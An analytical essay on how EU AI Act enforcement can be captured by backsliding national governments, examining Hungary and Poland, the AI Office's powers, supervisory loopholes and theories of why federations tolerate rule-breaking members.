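# AI oversight under democratic backsliding: how enforcement is captured and which supranational backstops work

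## How AI rules are enforced and how an enforcer is captured

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The law sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, imposes duties on makers and users of "high-risk" systems, and places light rules or none on most other software. EU institutions wrote the rules, but the 27 member states do most of the enforcing, each through authorities that its own government chooses and pays for.

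This arrangement assumes that national governments want the rules enforced. A government may not, particularly where the AI belongs to its own police or tax office. In a healthy democracy, judges, journalists and the opposition can then push back. A regulator is captured when those it should supervise control it. Democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts, media and other checks, makes capture easier. The captor is then usually the government, rather than the industry that writers on regulation usually have in mind.

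### Why unions leave enforcement to their members

Any federation must decide who carries out the laws its central government passes. Schütze (2010), in *From Rome to Lisbon*, distinguishes two designs. In the American design, the central government enforces its laws with its own officials, so its executive powers extend as far as its legislative powers. In the German design, the central government legislates more widely than it administers and relies on the member states to carry out the remaining laws.

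Like Germany, the EU mostly relies on its states to apply and enforce its laws. Where EU legislation doesn't specify how to do this or which bodies to use, member states decide, as Van Cleynenbreugel (2026) explains in *Administrative design obligations in European Union secondary legislation*. That freedom has shrunk. Across 18 policy fields, Van Cleynenbreugel found that EU laws increasingly prescribe what powers a national authority must have, and sometimes how a state must structure and staff it.

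In practice, the United States does not always follow the American model. Under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national standards, and the states then write plans and issue permits to meet them. American lawyers call this division cooperative federalism, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative Federalism and the Clean Air Act* (2025) outlines how it works.

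The reasons for decentralised enforcement are largely practical. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation describes a trade-off in which a central body can concentrate expertise and deal with harms that cross borders, while local officials know local conditions. *Of Fables and Federalism* (Andreen 2012) cites the view that Congress thought heavy state involvement a "practical necessity" if environmental law was to work. A central inspectorate able to check every employer, hospital and police force on a continent would cost a great deal, and voters tend to resent distant officials with coercive powers over local people.

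A common objection to local enforcement is that a national authority will go easy on its own country's companies. Networks of regulators and central agencies exist partly to counter that. It is much less clear that they help when the offender is the government that appoints the regulator.

### Who enforces the AI Act

In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) calls the enforcement system a hybrid. Two kinds of national authority enforce the rules for most AI systems. Notifying authorities approve private assessors, called notified bodies, which examine certain high-risk systems before they go on sale and issue certificates valid across the EU. Market surveillance authorities take over once a system is on the market or in use.

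Market surveillance authorities have the stronger powers. They take complaints from anyone, and they can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose fines, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Much of the daily work is routine, such as the sample checks on products and their paperwork described on the *Market surveillance* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator.

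The Act requires these authorities to act independently and governments to fund them adequately, but each government picks the body. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) compares a new agency, an existing regulator with an added task, and a specialist centre inside an existing regulator, mainly on expertise and speed. Governments' actual choices vary more widely. Italy named its national cybersecurity agency as its contact point for the Act, Latvia named its consumer protection centre, and Ireland named a government minister.

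Only the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind products such as ChatGPT. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

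Amendments in July 2026 also gave the Office sole charge of many AI systems built on the provider's own model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, lists exceptions. National authorities generally still oversee systems that police or border authorities provide themselves. They also generally oversee the conduct of organisations that use another company's system, such as a ministry that buys software off the shelf.

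Supervisors appointed by the state therefore do most of the oversight of its own use of AI. Before the Act became law, Konopczyński (2024) warned in *AI Policy in EU Illiberal Democracies* that the Commission would probably be unable to stop police forces from abusing AI under governments like those of Hungary and Poland.

The European AI Board links national and EU enforcement. Each member state has one representative on it, and a member state chairs it. A government keeps its seat even if it has captured its own regulator. Under *Article 66* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Board's task is to "advise and assist", and it cannot give orders to a national authority.

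Little of this enforcement system has been operating for long. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, eight of which have been illegal since February 2025. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* describes the postponement of the duties on high-risk systems, which will make up much of the national authorities' work. These duties now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. So most evidence on how AI regulators behave under political pressure has to come from older regulators that do similar jobs.

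### Hungary and Poland

Most of the European experience comes from two EU members, Hungary and Poland. Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz governed Hungary for 16 years from 2010, for most of that time with the two-thirds parliamentary majority needed to amend the constitution. It also governed through a "state of danger", an emergency regime that let ministers override acts of parliament. The Law and Justice party (PiS) governed Poland from 2015 to 2023. Konopczyński describes a political takeover of the justice system and partisan control of the police in both countries, and the use of Pegasus spyware against opposition politicians, activists and the media.

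PiS lost power after the 2023 election. Fidesz lost on 12 April 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of 199 seats (Wahl, 2026, *Hungary*). Magyar's government has used its own two-thirds majority to remove the president and to revive an age limit that ended the terms of four Constitutional Court judges. In July the Commission praised the new government's reforms but still found shortcomings, including few prosecutions for high-level corruption.

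Scholars commonly class both countries in these periods as illiberal or backsliding democracies. "Backsliding democracy" seems the better term, since voters in both countries were able to remove the government. Neither government accepted the charge. PiS defended its changes to the courts as the overdue removal of a judicial elite left over from communism. Orbán's government appealed to national sovereignty, and in December 2023 it set up a Sovereignty Protection Office, officially to protect Hungary's "constitutional identity". The sovereignty argument has some force where EU law leaves a matter to the member states, but little against the AI Act, which national governments adopted jointly with the European Parliament.

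### Four ways in which enforcement fails

An authority can shield the state's own use of AI. Suppose a tax office buys software that scores people for audit, and the scores are suspiciously high for donors to opposition parties. One donor complains. Eight months later, the market surveillance authority, whose director owes the post to the prime minister, replies that it sees no grounds for an investigation. The authority has practised forbearance, a deliberate choice not to use its powers. This did not require anyone to change a law or dismiss an official.

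The opposite danger is an authority that eagerly uses its powers against the wrong people. For example, a small news site might use an AI tool to sort leaked procurement records. The authority demands the tool's source code, opens a case over a missing label and announces the case to the press. The site may eventually win, but only after spending its annual budget on lawyers.

Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office is a parallel, though it was never an AI regulator. Juliane Kokott, an Advocate General who advises the EU Court of Justice, concluded in February 2026 that the threat of the office's investigations and accusatory reports could lead journalists to censor themselves. Wahl's account of the opinion shows that a backsliding government will aim investigative powers at critics. But Hungary created the office for that purpose, so the case is weaker evidence that an existing technical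 regulator would be used the same way.

Hollowing out means leaving a regulator in place but without the money, staff, powers or will to act. A hypothetical authority might have a website, a director and six posts, three of them vacant and none for an engineer. A complaint about an algorithm that cuts disability payments could wait there for two years, until the ministry replaces the software and the authority closes the file as moot, although the state has complied on paper. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires governments to report to the Commission on their authorities' resources every two years, but each government assesses its own provision, and the Act then provides only for a discussion in the AI Board and possible recommendations.

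Approving unsafe systems can hurt people anywhere in the union, whereas shielding, harassment and hollowing out mostly hurt people who live under the government responsible. Suppose a notifying authority accepts an assessor that belongs to a minister's business partner. After only a glance at the paperwork, the assessor certifies software that reads chest scans, and the software misses tumours in patients whose scans come from older machines. Hospitals in Portugal and Finland buy it because it is certified. Other governments therefore have a selfish reason to object to such approvals.

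### Capture or mere incapacity

An authority may fail to act because a minister controls it or because it has too few staff. It may also be controlled by the industry it regulates, because it depends on companies for expertise or its staff hope to work for them later. In all three cases, a complainant sees only that there is no decision. The evidence that would distinguish them, such as a phone call from a ministry or an unsigned draft ruling, stays inside the authority.

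The first year of the AI Act shows how hard the distinction is to draw. Governments had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, Marcelin reports, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. Hungary's and Poland's entries were blank, but so were Germany's, France's and Sweden's. By then, Poland's PiS government had been out of office for more than two years. Denmark, which is not generally counted as a backsliding state, still had no national supervisor in August, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). EU legislators acknowledged the delays across the union in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

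The Brussels unit that evaluates the most advanced models is also short of staff. It had 36 people when its new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By October, the Commission was being criticised for the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, as reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A missing or idle authority is therefore poor evidence of capture by itself.

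Patterns of enforcement are better evidence of capture. An authority that merely lacks staff should be slow with everyone, so if it is slow with the interior ministry but quick with a newspaper, staffing is probably not the only problem. Refusing an offer of money or seconded experts is another sign, since a government that is only short of capacity has little reason to refuse. Neither sign is conclusive. Cases against ministries can be harder for legitimate reasons, such as secrecy rules.

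Political and industry capture can also occur together. Konopczyński found that the Fidesz and PiS governments, despite talking about digital sovereignty, put the demands of industry and large foreign corporations first in their AI policies. If a government buys surveillance software from a favoured supplier, both the government and the supplier benefit when the regulator stays silent.

Diagnosing why an authority is failing matters because the remedy for one problem can worsen another. Money and training help an authority that lacks capacity, but they also help one that is already harassing critics to do so more effectively.

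### What a backstop has to do

A backstop is a power above the national level that operates when the national enforcer fails. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a similar power over enforcement by states. Wake Forest University's *American Federalism and the Environment* explains that if the EPA believes a state is enforcing pollution law badly or not at all, it can bring its own case against the polluter without the state's agreement.

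That suggests a test to apply to every safeguard: does it act without the consent of the offending government, and soon enough to matter?

Even without a formal veto, a government can in effect withhold consent to an investigation if the central body depends on its officials for access, documents or a search of the premises. The AI Office is exposed to this risk because, when an investigation on a member state's territory involves a public authority's data or AI system, the relevant national market surveillance authority has to assist it. If that authority is captured, the Office would be asking for help from the body whose failure led it to investigate.

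How quickly enforcement must come depends on the harm. Software that picks out voters for intimidation has done its damage by polling day, but a biased benefits algorithm does damage every month until someone switches it off, so even a late order against it helps. The case over Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office gives a sense of the usual pace. Hungary adopted the law behind it in December 2023, and the Commission took Hungary to court. The Advocate General's non-binding opinion came 26 months after the law was adopted, and voters removed the government two months later.

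## What the text of the EU AI Act lets a government do

A government that wants to protect its own use of AI has its best opportunity when it chooses the supervisor, before any case begins. Each member state must tell the Commission which authorities it has named, but the Commission cannot reject them. If the Commission believes a choice breaks the Act, it can open an infringement procedure, which can lead to the EU Court of Justice, but the authority keeps working in the meantime.

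How much a government gains from this freedom depends on how independent the authority must be, which varies with the AI's purpose.

### Degrees of independence

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 70 requires every national authority under the Act to act "independently, impartially and without bias", so as to safeguard the objectivity of its work. The article has no rules on who appoints the head of an authority, how long the head serves or when a government may dismiss them. It also does not expressly forbid a minister to give instructions. This wording suits product safety, where the usual worry is that an inspector favours a manufacturer, and an inspector of lifts or toys can work inside a ministry without much harm.

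Data protection authorities, the national regulators of personal data, have far stronger protection. EU law requires them to act with complete independence, and their members may not take instructions from anyone. Members serve for at least four years, and a government can remove them early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify for the post. Each authority chooses its own staff and has a separate public budget.

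The AI Act borrows this standard for the areas in which a state has the most power over people. Article 74(8), set out on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, lists law enforcement, migration and border control, the courts and democratic processes, along with biometric systems used for such purposes. A government must assign oversight of AI in these areas to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same conditions, set out in Articles 41 to 44 of the EU's directive on police data. The Act's recitals, the numbered passages of its preamble that help courts to interpret it, support a strict reading. One of them, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 159* page, calls for these authorities to be able to act with "complete independence" and to obtain all the personal data that a system processes.

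A government could argue that "the same conditions" concern how it sets up a body, not how the body works afterwards. The argument looks weak, because Article 42 of the directive, which bans instructions, is within the range that the Act cites. A court might still take years to reject it.

The gaps in Article 74(8) seem more useful to a hostile government. AI that decides on welfare benefits, school places or public-sector jobs is covered only by the Article 70 standard, although a government can also use those decisions to hurt its critics. Another recital excludes AI that tax offices use for administrative work from the law enforcement category, so software that scores taxpayers for audit might not count as high-risk at all.

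### Whom governments have chosen

One week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, 13 member states had announced no authorities and 21 had not submitted an implementing law, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. By 17 June 2026, nine states had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Another 12 had named one of the two authorities or had draft laws or announcements, and six had named neither. The 2026 counts come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference site on the Act.

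*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives a very different picture, reporting that every member state notified its authorities as required. The two accounts probably count different things. The figure of 2,000 includes the existing inspectors of toys, cosmetics, fertilisers and dozens of other products, who will encounter AI in the goods they already check. It does not show whether anybody supervises a police force's software.

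The Commission's list of contact points is also unreliable. In spring 2026, three of its eight entries were awaiting a final national decision. Hungary's entry was blank, although Hungary had named its authority the previous October. Even a completed designation may have little practical effect. Denmark is one of the nine because of a law in force since August 2025, but B.T. found that it still had no national supervisor a year later.

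The Future of Life Institute's country notes show how far the choices differ in their distance from government.

| Member state | Main market surveillance authority | Notifying authority | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Minister for Enterprise Development | National Accreditation Authority | In force |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Agency for Digital Italy | In force |
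| Ireland | 15 existing bodies, with a minister as contact point | Two ministers and two regulators | In force |
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | Commissioner of Communications | In force |
| Luxembourg | Data protection authority | Three bodies | Draft law |
| Poland | A new AI commission | Minister of Digitalisation | Passed by the lower house |

Hungary was among the quicker states. According to CADE's *Hungary’s AI implementation law enters into force*, most of its Act LXXV of 2025 took effect on 1 December 2025, and the law leaves the designation of authorities to the government. The government designated them by decree. According to CMS, the minister can order an end to unlawful conduct, impose fines up to the Act's maximum or settle a case by written agreement. A sectoral regulator handling a case must ask for the minister's opinion before deciding whether the system complies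 with the Act. The central bank supervises AI in financial services, and a new AI council only advises.

A minister may well be able to act "independently, impartially and without bias" between two software companies, and Ireland also gives ministers formal roles under the Act. But a minister can hardly be independent of the government when the system under investigation belongs to another ministry. Choosing a minister as the authority for police and border systems would be plainly unlawful, since no serving minister meets the data protection standard. CMS finds it unclear how Hungary's rules apply to cases, such as data protection cases, that are outside the minister's competence and have no sectoral procedure. Police AI might fall into the same gap.

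The Future of Life Institute's June list still showed the minister in the role two months after the election that removed Fidesz from power. Péter Magyar's cabinet can move the role to another body by decree, without a vote in parliament, and a later cabinet could move it back the same way.

Italy chose two government agencies as its AI supervisors, in a law that took effect on 10 October 2025 and was the first of its kind in the EU. One of them, the cybersecurity agency, answers to the prime minister, which is probably compatible with Article 70 for commercial products. The agency would have to meet the stricter conditions before it could supervise police or border AI, though Italy could give that work to another body instead. Even a government that isn't backsliding may prefer a supervisor it can influence, and a successor with worse intentions would inherit the arrangement.

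### Approving the assessors

The Act gives other governments much more say over notified bodies, the private assessors. An assessor applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is based. If the authority approves, it must notify the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the assessor holds an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence. An objection stops the assessor from starting work until the Commission decides whether the approval is justified.

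The Commission can also intervene later. Article 37 requires it to investigate, where necessary, if there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence. If the body falls short, the Commission asks the member state to correct the problem, and if the state doesn't, the Commission can itself suspend or withdraw the body's approval. It must first consult a committee of national representatives, but no single government can block the decision there, so this backstop works even when the offending government objects. However, the article sets no deadline, and much of the evidence will have to come from the notifying authority whose judgement is in doubt.

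The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, creates a temporary exception for assessors already approved under certain product laws, such as the one on medical devices. They may assess high-risk AI in those products before they have an approval under the AI Act, provided their original approval covered certain requirements for notified bodies. They have 18 months from 27 July 2026 to apply for approval under the Act. The exception has the reasonable aim of avoiding a shortage of assessors, but it means that some will temporarily work on the basis of older decisions by national authorities.

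Outside assessment covers a limited set of systems, mainly some biometric ones and products that already needed a certificate. Providers check most other high-risk systems themselves. A welfare ministry that builds its own software for benefits decisions would sign its own declaration that the software complies with the Act.

When a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body (Future of Life Institute infographic, 2024). This keeps a minister's business partner from certifying the system. But the same authority approves the system and later inspects it, so both checks would fail if that authority were captured. The police also couldn't turn to a better assessor abroad.

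### Exceptions for police and security

Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority may allow a high-risk system into use before it has been assessed, for "exceptional reasons of public security" among other grounds. This permission applies only in the authority's own country and only while the assessment is being carried out, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure*. In an emergency, the police can start using the system without permission and request it during or after the use.

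This power is also subject to an outside check. The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states of each authorisation. They have 15 days to object, and the Commission can then find the authorisation unjustified, in which case the authority must withdraw it. But the authority may leave out sensitive operational data about police work, so another government may learn little more than that a system exists and have little basis for an objection. Hungary's long "state of danger" also suggests how far a government can stretch the meaning of "exceptional".

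Real-time remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without significant delay, from features such as the face. Article 5 bans the police from doing this in public places, with exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing serious threats such as terrorist attacks, and locating suspects in serious crimes. A member state can use these exceptions only if it passes a law allowing them. It must send that law to the Commission within 30 days of adopting it, but it doesn't need the Commission's approval.

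Each use then requires permission from a court or an independent administrative authority in the same country. In urgent cases, the police can begin first and apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results. These safeguards are serious where judges are free to refuse, but a government that has packed the courts has some influence over the judges who apply the law as well as over the law itself.

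The police may also be able to avoid the stricter rules by delaying identification. The Act's definition of real-time identification includes "limited short delays" to prevent circumvention, but it doesn't specify how many minutes or hours that covers (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the whole law). A government can therefore claim that its system identifies people after the event and is only high-risk. The distinction is already at issue in the dispute over facial recognition by Hungary's police.

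The widest exception is national security. The Act doesn't apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them, so a private contractor working for an intelligence service can also be exempt. Because the use must be exclusive, a camera network that serves both the intelligence service and the ordinary police stays within the Act for its police use. The EU Court of Justice also held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about communications data, that a state can't escape EU law merely by citing national security. But the government classifies a system first and can do so in secret, and people can't challenge the classification in court unless they know the system exists.

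Secrecy also limits the supervision of ordinary policing. Police and border systems are registered in a part of the EU's database that the public can't see. When a police force is the provider of its own system, the technical documentation stays on police premises, and Article 78 lets only supervisory staff with the right security clearance see it. Part of the executive normally grants those clearances, so an interior ministry could obstruct an authority without changing its formal independence, for example by taking 14 months to clear its only biometrics expert.

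The rules on stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. If a single unit is lawfully in use before the start date, the European Parliament and Council's text lets the provider supply more units of the same design on the same terms. An interior ministry that installed one risk-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore spend the next two and a half years rolling out the same design before the high-risk rules applied to it, though the bans in Article 5 would apply throughout.

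### Fines and documents

A market surveillance authority can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover for a banned practice. But Article 99 leaves each member state to decide how far its authorities may fine public bodies such as ministries, and a government can persuade its parliament to rule out such fines. EU institutions don't have that choice, because the Act lets the European Data Protection Supervisor, the independent regulator of EU bodies, fine them.

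A fine on a ministry largely moves public money from one account to another, so losing the power to impose one matters less than it may seem. An authority can still order the ministry to stop using the system. But a fine also produces a public finding that states an amount, which opposition politicians and journalists can use, while an ordinary corrective order is easier to overlook.

Other public bodies can put pressure on a passive authority. Article 77 gives those that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, ombudsmen and data protection authorities, access to the documents that the Act requires for high-risk systems. Originally they could request these documents directly but had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since July 2026 their requests under the Act go through that authority, which must respond without undue delay and, if necessary, get the documents from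 the provider or user.

For a small equality body in a healthy democracy, this may be an improvement, since an authority with technical staff now pursues the request. In a country with a captured authority, the request goes to the people it is meant to check. Rights bodies keep whatever powers they have under other laws, so an ombudsman who cannot compel answers loses more than a body that can. Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, stressed that data protection authorities keep all their existing powers over AI that processes personal data, including systems that are not high-risk.

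Some countries also have few such bodies. Germany and Spain each list 20, whereas Hungary lists one, its data protection authority. A short list leaves a government fewer bodies to control, though it isn't proof of bad intentions (Latvia also lists only one). Individuals can complain too, but complaints about a ministry's software usually go to the same national authority.

### What moved to the AI Office

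The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved some of this work from national authorities to the AI Office. The office now has sole charge of AI on the largest platforms and search engines, and of many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or another company in its group. The European Parliament had backed the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

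In those cases, the Office meets the first half of the test for a backstop quite well. It can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint, without waiting for a national authority. Its officials can enter business premises, copy data, question staff and seal offices. A national judge can check that a search isn't arbitrary or excessive but cannot review whether the investigation is necessary. If a company resists, it faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, and the national authority must help the inspectors, with the police if needed.

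The law still gives a captured national authority some ways to interfere. Before inspecting a company, the AI Office has to inform the market surveillance authority of the country where the company is based. This is sensible coordination in most of Europe, but a captured authority could warn the company. The Office also has to send that authority copies of its formal requests for information. In addition, the Office has no guarantee of independence from the Commission's leadership.

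The exceptions keep much of the state's AI under national supervision. They cover critical infrastructure, AI in regulated products such as medical devices, many systems that financial institutions provide, and the administration of justice. They also cover systems "provided by" police and border authorities. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes this exception as covering AI *used for* law enforcement, which is broader than the law's wording. As written, the law has the Office supervise a company that sells the police a tool built on the company's own model, but not the police force that uses the tool.

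Suppose an interior ministry wants software that reads social media posts and ranks people by how likely they are to organise a protest. If it buys from a company that makes both the software and the model, the AI Office can examine the product. If it hires a local contractor to build the same software on somebody else's model, the product stays under national supervision, and the Office can examine only the underlying general-purpose model. The ministry could also put the software into service under its own name, which would make the ministry the provider. Neither of these alternatives requires a secret service or a change in the law, and a procurement officer could choose one without noticing the effect on supervision.

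Software for influencing elections is in the same category of high-risk AI as tools for judges, but the Omnibus left only the administration of justice in that category to national authorities. The AI Office therefore oversees a product for influencing voters if its maker also built the model. This may be the Omnibus's most valuable transfer of oversight for protecting against backsliding.

### Do 27 authorities back each other up?

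One argument for decentralised enforcement is that a government that captures one national authority leaves 26 others working, whereas a captured central regulator would fail the whole EU at once. The Act supports this argument for products sold in several countries.

Under Article 79, the Finnish authority can, for example, test software that reads chest scans and order corrections, unless another EU law on the product already provides an equivalent procedure. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, if the company fails to comply, the authority takes provisional measures to restrict the software in Finland and notifies the Commission and the other member states.

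They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a banned practice. If nobody objects, the Act treats the measure as justified, and authorities in other member states must act too. If somebody does, the Union safeguard procedure begins and the Commission decides. According to the European Commission's *Article 81* page, it has six months from the original notification, or 60 days for a banned practice. If the Commission sides with Finland, all member states must take appropriate restrictive measures, including the one whose own authority chose not to act. Failure to comply would then be an open breach of EU law, which is much easier to prove than a pattern of lost files.

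The procedure can also protect a company from harassment. If a captured authority bans a newspaper's document-sorting tool, another country's authority can object, or the Commission can step in if it considers the ban contrary to EU law. The captured authority must withdraw the ban if the Commission finds it unjustified. But the procedure covers only restrictions on a system, so it doesn't help against repeated demands for data or a hostile press release, which may be all the authority needs to harass the company.

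Nobody can use Article 81 against inaction, because the procedure starts from a measure that an authority has taken, and an authority that shields its own government takes none. Only another market surveillance authority or the Commission can start the procedure, not a complainant, an equality body or an opposition party. A captured authority has the same right to object as any other, so it can delay the EU-wide effect of another authority's measure but can't stop it.

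Authorities in the other 26 member states have little power over AI that a state uses only at home. The Finnish authority can't inspect Hungarian police software, and a Finnish ban would have no effect because nobody sells the software in Finland. National authorities and the Commission may propose joint investigations under Article 74, but only for categories of high-risk system that present a serious risk in at least two member states. Data protection law has a European board to keep national regulators consistent, but that board has no role in enforcing the AI Act, as Wiewiórowski told members of the European Parliament.

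This hypothetical example assumes that each authority has a one-in-ten chance of being useless, independently of the others. The chance that all 27 are useless is practically zero, so a dangerous product sold across the EU should meet at least one competent inspector. A domestic police system faces only one authority, so its chance of escaping scrutiny remains one in ten. For assessors, having more authorities increases the risk, because a bad assessor needs only one lax notifying authority. The chance that at least one of the 27 is lax is about 94% (1 − 0.9²⁷), which is why the right to object to new assessors matters so much.

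The redundancy argument is mostly right about commercial products, though even there the authorities are not independent of one another. Each may assume that a larger neighbour is testing the popular products, and a shortage of engineers affects them all. The argument is mostly wrong about the state's own AI, where a backsliding government has most reason to interfere.

### What the text can't settle

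Few people would conclude that AI was better supervised in Hungary than in Germany, even though by June 2026 Hungary had formally completed its designations and Germany had not. The Act can require an authority to be independent, but its text doesn't show whether the director takes calls from the prime minister's office or whether staff have learned which cases to avoid. Evidence of that has to come from the histories of authorities that have been under pressure.

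Official reports may not reveal much either. Market surveillance authorities must report to the Commission every year on banned practices in their country, but a captured authority that never looked for any can truthfully report that it found none. Even a report made in good faith can be hard to interpret. When the European Data Protection Supervisor asked EU institutions to check their own systems against the bans, they reported no prohibited practices, which may well be correct but relies on their own assessment.

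The text also leaves open whether the Commission will investigate an assessor, challenge an emergency authorisation or take a government to court over the authority that government has named. For nearly all of these steps, the Commission must decide to confront a member state whose vote it may soon need on another matter.

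## Theories of why unions tolerate members that break their rules

The European Commission may have good evidence that a government has broken EU rules and still not act. Political scientists have studied this reluctance in the EU and in older federations, though they have usually focused on unfair elections and packed courts rather than regulators. They disagree about what protects the offending government, and therefore about which backstops would work.

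### The authoritarian equilibrium

Kelemen (2017), in *Europe's Other Democratic Deficit*, argued that EU membership can help a backsliding government stay in power, a result he called an "authoritarian equilibrium". The argument begins with the European Parliament, where national parties sit in cross-border groups that gain influence with every seat. Hungary's Fidesz, led by Viktor Orbán, brought seats to the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group, until the two split in 2021. Its partners therefore had a reason to protect Orbán from sanctions. Poland's PiS belonged to a smaller group, and the EU reacted somewhat more firmly to Poland.

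The national opposition gets no such help. EU law forbids EU-level parties to fund national ones, and many voters would see such funding as foreign meddling. EU party politics is therefore developed enough to protect an elected autocrat but not to help anyone replace him. Making the EU more democratic, for example by giving the Parliament more say over who leads the Commission, can strengthen this protection because it makes each seat more valuable.

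Kelemen argues in *The European Union's Authoritarian Equilibrium* that EU funds and migration also help authoritarian governments stay in power. A ruling party in a poorer member state can use EU funds to reward its supporters without raising taxes. Free movement lets dissatisfied citizens leave for other EU countries, which weakens the opposition, and the money they send home helps the economy.

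If this is right, the Commission will act against governments with few allies in Brussels and hesitate over those whose parties help it pass laws. Open repression embarrasses a government's allies, so a government that relies on them will probably prefer subtle ways of capturing a regulator. One of the subtlest is to leave an engineering post vacant. Emigration could make this easier, since the engineers and lawyers able to examine a police system can probably find work abroad more readily than most people.

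The effect of EU money is less clear. A government that relies on EU funds to reward its supporters also has more to lose if the EU withholds them. This could strengthen conditionality, the practice of tying EU money to respect for the rule of law or to agreed reforms.

Many legal scholars blame weak legal powers instead. When the EU successfully defended Romania's constitutional order, it had a special monitoring arrangement left over from Romania's accession, which it lacked for Hungary and Poland. Kelemen accepts that this helped but points out that the EU also did not use the powers it had against Hungary. The most severe of these, the Article 7 procedure, can suspend a member state's voting rights, but only after all the other governments agree that there is a serious breach. *Democratic backsliding in the European Union* (Holesch and Kyriazi, 2020) describes how the Hungarian and Polish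 governments protected each other from EU sanctions.

Under the AI Act, no single government can stop the Commission from suspending a bad assessor, which makes it easier to test whether the Commission tolerates violations because its powers are weak. If it suspends bad assessors approved by governments whose support it doesn't need but spares those approved by its allies, weak powers can't explain the difference.

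In *Supplying Infringements*, Waters (2023) offers the less political explanation that the Commission runs out of time. Waters used the notes of its weekly meetings from 2005 to 2020 to measure how much attention went to crises. The Commission opened fewer infringement procedures when crises filled its agenda, and more when members of the European Parliament sent it more written questions. On this view, a run of incidents at large AI companies could delay a case about a ministry's benefits software even if nobody in Brussels wanted to protect the ministry.

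Scheppele's *The Treaties Without a Guardian* is more critical. Drawing on interviews by two other researchers, it argues that the Commission's leaders chose forbearance to win governments' support for their other plans. Staff then prepared fewer cases because so many ended in private talks with national governments. Hiring more staff should help if Waters is right, but it won't change a policy of forbearance.

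Voters have since removed both governments. After PiS lost power, Kelemen acknowledged in *Will the EU Escape Its Autocracy Trap?* that the EU had become more assertive, but he did not expect it to escape the equilibrium soon. Then Orbán lost in April 2026. By then Fidesz had lost the EPP's protection and about €16 billion of EU money was blocked, according to Szelényi's *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (2026). A defender of the theory can therefore reply that Orbán lost after two of his three supports had weakened. But *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a campaign group's account of the election, credits local organising and a focus on everyday economic worries. One election isn't enough to tell whether the weakened supports or the campaign mattered more.

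### Authoritarian provinces in democratic countries

Gibson (2005), in *Boundary Control*, studied provinces that remained authoritarian after their country became democratic. In any unequal fight, the stronger side wants to keep the conflict private and the weaker side wants to bring in outsiders. A provincial ruler therefore tries to dominate local politics, gain influence in the capital and control the channels between the two, a strategy Gibson calls boundary control.

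Carlos Juárez first became governor of Santiago del Estero, a poor Argentine province, in 1949 and still dominated its politics half a century later. Then the murders of two young women, which were linked to the provincial elite and security services, set off protests that attracted the national press. President Néstor Kirchner removed the provincial government in April 2004. He also had a factional motive, since Juárez had long been allied with Kirchner's rivals. Leaders of the party the two men shared opposed the move.

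In the Mexican state of Oaxaca, by contrast, national democratization strengthened the authoritarian governor. When an opposition candidate won the presidency in 2000, the old ruling party still dominated Congress and most states, so the new president needed its governors and had little reason to challenge them.

The American South is a much longer case. Mickey (2015), in *Paths Out of Dixie*, describes the Southern states from the 1890s to the early 1970s as pockets of authoritarian rule that a federal democracy sustained. Scalawag's review of the book, *Robert Mickey, Paths Out of Dixie* (2015), explains that the national Democratic Party's dependence on these states largely protected them from federal interference. In the 1930s, President Franklin Roosevelt told Black leaders that he couldn't support a law against lynching because Southerners held key positions on most congressional committees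 and would block every bill he proposed.

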